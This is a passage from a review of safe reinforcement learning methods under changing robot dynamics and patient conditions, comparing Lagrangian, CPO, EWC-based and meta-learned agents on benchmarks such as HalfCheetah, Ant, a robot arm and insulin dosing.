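| HalfCheetah | CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| HalfCheetah | PID-Lagrangian | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
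| HalfCheetah | Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| Ant | CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 ± 369 |
| Ant | PID-Lagrangian | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 ± 83 |
| Ant | Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 |
| Arm | PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| Arm | CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| Arm | PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
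| Arm | PID-Lagrangian | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| Arm | Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |

PID control reduced the average cost of the Lagrangian method by 31% on HalfCheetah and 21% on Ant, with little change in reward. On HalfCheetah, it lowered the cost for the intact robot and the one without a back leg, but raised it from 77 to 119 for the one without a front leg. The largest difference, a drop from 1,611 to 1,075 on the intact robot, is about 1.8 standard errors with five seeds, so it could be due to chance.

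Safe EWC had the lowest cost overall on both running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and its reward matched or slightly exceeded that of the other safe methods. The Ant results are more convincing, because Safe EWC's cost was lowest in all three conditions and varied little between seeds. But on HalfCheetah without a front leg, its cost averaged 359, compared with 39 for CPO.

On the arm, PID-Lagrangian had the lowest cost but succeeded in only 1% of attempts, while CPO succeeded in 85% at nearly four times the cost. A low cost may only mean that the agent never learned the task, since the arm can avoid knocking over the mug by staying away from it. Similarly, the running robots can stay under the speed limit by moving slowly. On HalfCheetah, an agent that replayed old experience had a cost of only 667, but its reward was 505, about a quarter of PPO's.

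No method had zero cost on any task. But the Lagrangian methods and CPO were allowed a cost of up to 25 per episode, whereas Safe EWC penalises every unsafe step. Comparing total costs therefore favours Safe EWC, and the totals don't show how often each agent exceeded the limit.

### What the averages hide

Most of the danger on HalfCheetah comes when the robot's missing leg is restored. PPO, which does not take the speed limit into account, had a cost of 20,007 per visit with the intact robot, but only 903 without a front leg and 1,196 without a back leg. A damaged robot is usually too slow to break the limit, but it can speed again once it has its leg back, much as a thaw gives the delivery robot an incentive to drive fast.

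Coursey and colleagues attribute the arm's poor success rates to an inherent conflict between safety and the task, but the button task doesn't fit this explanation well. PPO succeeded every time with an average cost of 4,296, lower than any constrained method's, while PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 28% of attempts at a cost of 121,709. The costs vary enormously between seeds, but they suggest that a skilled policy can push the button without disturbing the mug much.

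The limit may be part of the problem. The researchers kept it at 25 for the arm because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable. But a CMDP limit applies to the sum over an episode, which here has 500 steps. If the software applied the limit this way, it allowed an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees. Such a strict limit could have discouraged the Lagrangian agents from going near the mug, although CPO learned the tasks with the same limit.

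Safe EWC has a similar problem of scale. At 5 per degree, the penalty for a fallen mug is 450 per step, and the researchers acknowledge that the scale of the reward can reduce task success. A fixed penalty suited the running robots because the same speed limit applied throughout and they could always slow down, but the delivery robot needs different penalties on ice and on a dry floor.

The test conditions also favoured Safe EWC in two ways. The researchers told the agents when each task changed, which EWC needs to know in order to store its weights, but a Lagrange multiplier doesn't use this information. They also tuned the safe methods on the first task alone, but they tuned PPO with EWC on the first two tasks, and Safe EWC used the resulting settings. They argue that tuning on early tasks is realistic, because an operator won't know what conditions a robot will meet later.

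It is also unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding it to PPO on HalfCheetah left the forgetting score at 0.242 and reduced the cost only from 7,368 to 6,423. Adding the penalty as well reduced the cost to 393. The study didn't test PPO with only the penalty, which might have achieved most of the improvement by itself.

In another experiment, the researchers moved the penalty from the reward to the loss, and the cost returned to 6,423. The penalty probably had no effect, since the reward, forgetting and cost all match those of PPO with EWC to the last reported digit. Recorded costs are constants, so adding them to the loss doesn't change its gradient. The researchers instead suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms.

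### Forgetting how to be safe

The forgetting score covers only reward, so Coursey and colleagues also plotted costs around each change in the arm's task. CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned later, although the rule about the mug never changed. The researchers conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

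The jump on the second visit is better evidence of forgetting than the jump on the first, because before the first visit CPO had never pushed the button and had no safe way of pushing it to forget. CPO also has to collect data on the new task before it can correct its policy. Safe EWC had no such jump, but it succeeded on only 39% of button attempts, so it may have kept the mug upright partly by not reaching past it.

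CPO also lost more reward to forgetting than the other safe methods. When HalfCheetah lost its back leg for the second time, CPO's reward started about 2,078 below where it had ended the first time. This may have little to do with safety constraints, because CPO uses a different underlying algorithm, TRPO, and learned faster, so it had more reward to lose. Its network on HalfCheetah was also four times as wide as those of the Lagrangian agents.

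PID-Lagrangian had the same forgetting score as PPO on HalfCheetah, and the researchers accept that a safe method without special memory may be enough in some settings. In the pilot study, a single policy could handle milder changes, such as different masses or friction, so the researchers removed legs to make the problem harder. Their benchmarks are therefore a better test of how agents cope with drastic damage than with gradual wear.

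Another new algorithm, CF-EWC, is meant to make agents forget unsafe habits. It divides each sample's contribution to the importance Fᵢ by 1 + c, so weights that produced high-cost actions get less protection. This hardly helped. The cost on HalfCheetah was 6,294, close to that of PPO with ordinary EWC, and on Ant it was higher than PPO's. Weaker protection lets the network abandon an unsafe habit but doesn't train it to act safely.

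### New physics and new patients

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested smaller but more frequent changes in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They changed gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping in every episode, and trained two robots on four navigation tasks each, with a cost limit of zero and three seeds. PPO-Lagrangian received the true values of these quantities as an input, but after two million training steps it still violated the constraint in 1.1% to 13.4% of time steps, depending on the robot and task.

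The researchers then added a shield that predicts the next state from recent experience, and a training term that discourages unsafe actions. On the worst task, a point robot moving in a circle, these additions reduced PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on how many actions the shield considered. But with a car navigating to a goal, the rate was 3.4% without the additions and between 3.4% and 3.8% with them. Kwon and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results to errors in the shield's predictions.

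Agents were also tested with physical parameters outside the training range and with more obstacles. CPO and Sauté RL kept violations low but earned little reward, while results for the other existing methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, varied widely.

In diabetes treatment, conditions change from one patient to the next because each responds differently to insulin. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms learned to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients. Policies that met their constraints in training often broke them with new patients. A shield that adapted its predictions to each patient increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13% to 14% for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

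This shield lowers the probability of risky actions but doesn't reduce it to zero, so it isn't a hard filter. It also stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. Part of that range is unsafe, since dangerously low glucose begins at 70. Kwon, Lamp and Feng mention safe meta-learning as an alternative, but warn that it often needs many interactions and may break constraints while it adapts.

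### Lagrangian and meta-learned agents side by side

Li and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tested three meta-learned agents that infer the current task from recent experience. PEARL has no protection against unsafe behaviour. PEARL-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to limit expected cost. ISDAC, their own method, is based on the probability of staying safe forever.

In one set of tasks, HalfCheetah had to run forwards or backwards at no more than 6 metres per second. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so targets above 1.5 were unsafe to reach. The agents trained on 100 target speeds and were then tested on 30 others. PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian broke it less often, but still regularly. ISDAC almost never broke it and earned competitive rewards.

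The experiment shows that adding a multiplier to a meta-learned agent may not be enough. ISDAC also uses a multiplier, so the experiment doesn't show that multipliers are the problem. But ISDAC's multiplier enforces a stricter constraint, and a filter replaces actions that look unsafe. Li and colleagues didn't test these two differences separately, so either could explain the improvement. If PEARL-Lagrangian's cost limit was above zero, it also wasn't trained to eliminate violations completely.

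The changes were also fairly mild. Each task stayed the same for a whole episode, and the new target speeds came from the same range as the training speeds. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies unseen target speeds as new examples of a familiar task. In its harder test, goals and obstacles are near the centre during training and near the edges afterwards.

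Li and colleagues left out the methods of Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu because they couldn't get satisfactory results from those methods with the amount of experience available. The methods may need more data, but their safety under the same conditions is unknown.

### Comparisons still missing

Nobody appears to have compared an ordinary PID-Lagrangian agent with a meta-learned agent on the same series of unannounced changes, counting the violations after each change. All three agents in the experiment by Li and colleagues were meta-learned, while the Vanderbilt study included no meta-learned agents. A fair comparison would also have to include the harm done during meta-training, unless the meta-training took place entirely in simulation.

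No one also seems to have tested MetaL or Meta SAC-Lag with dynamics that change during training, although a learning rate that has fallen almost to zero should do the most damage under those conditions. Nor does anyone seem to have trained a learned optimiser such as OPEN under a cost limit. Combining a Lagrange multiplier with EWC would be a simpler experiment, and Coursey and colleagues suggest work in this direction.

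They also leave hard constraints for future work. A useful next experiment would add the same safety filter to each of their agents and count every unsafe step, especially in the first episodes after a repair. The running robots would suit this test because the simulator measures their speed at every step, and the filter would have to keep working as legs are lost and restored.
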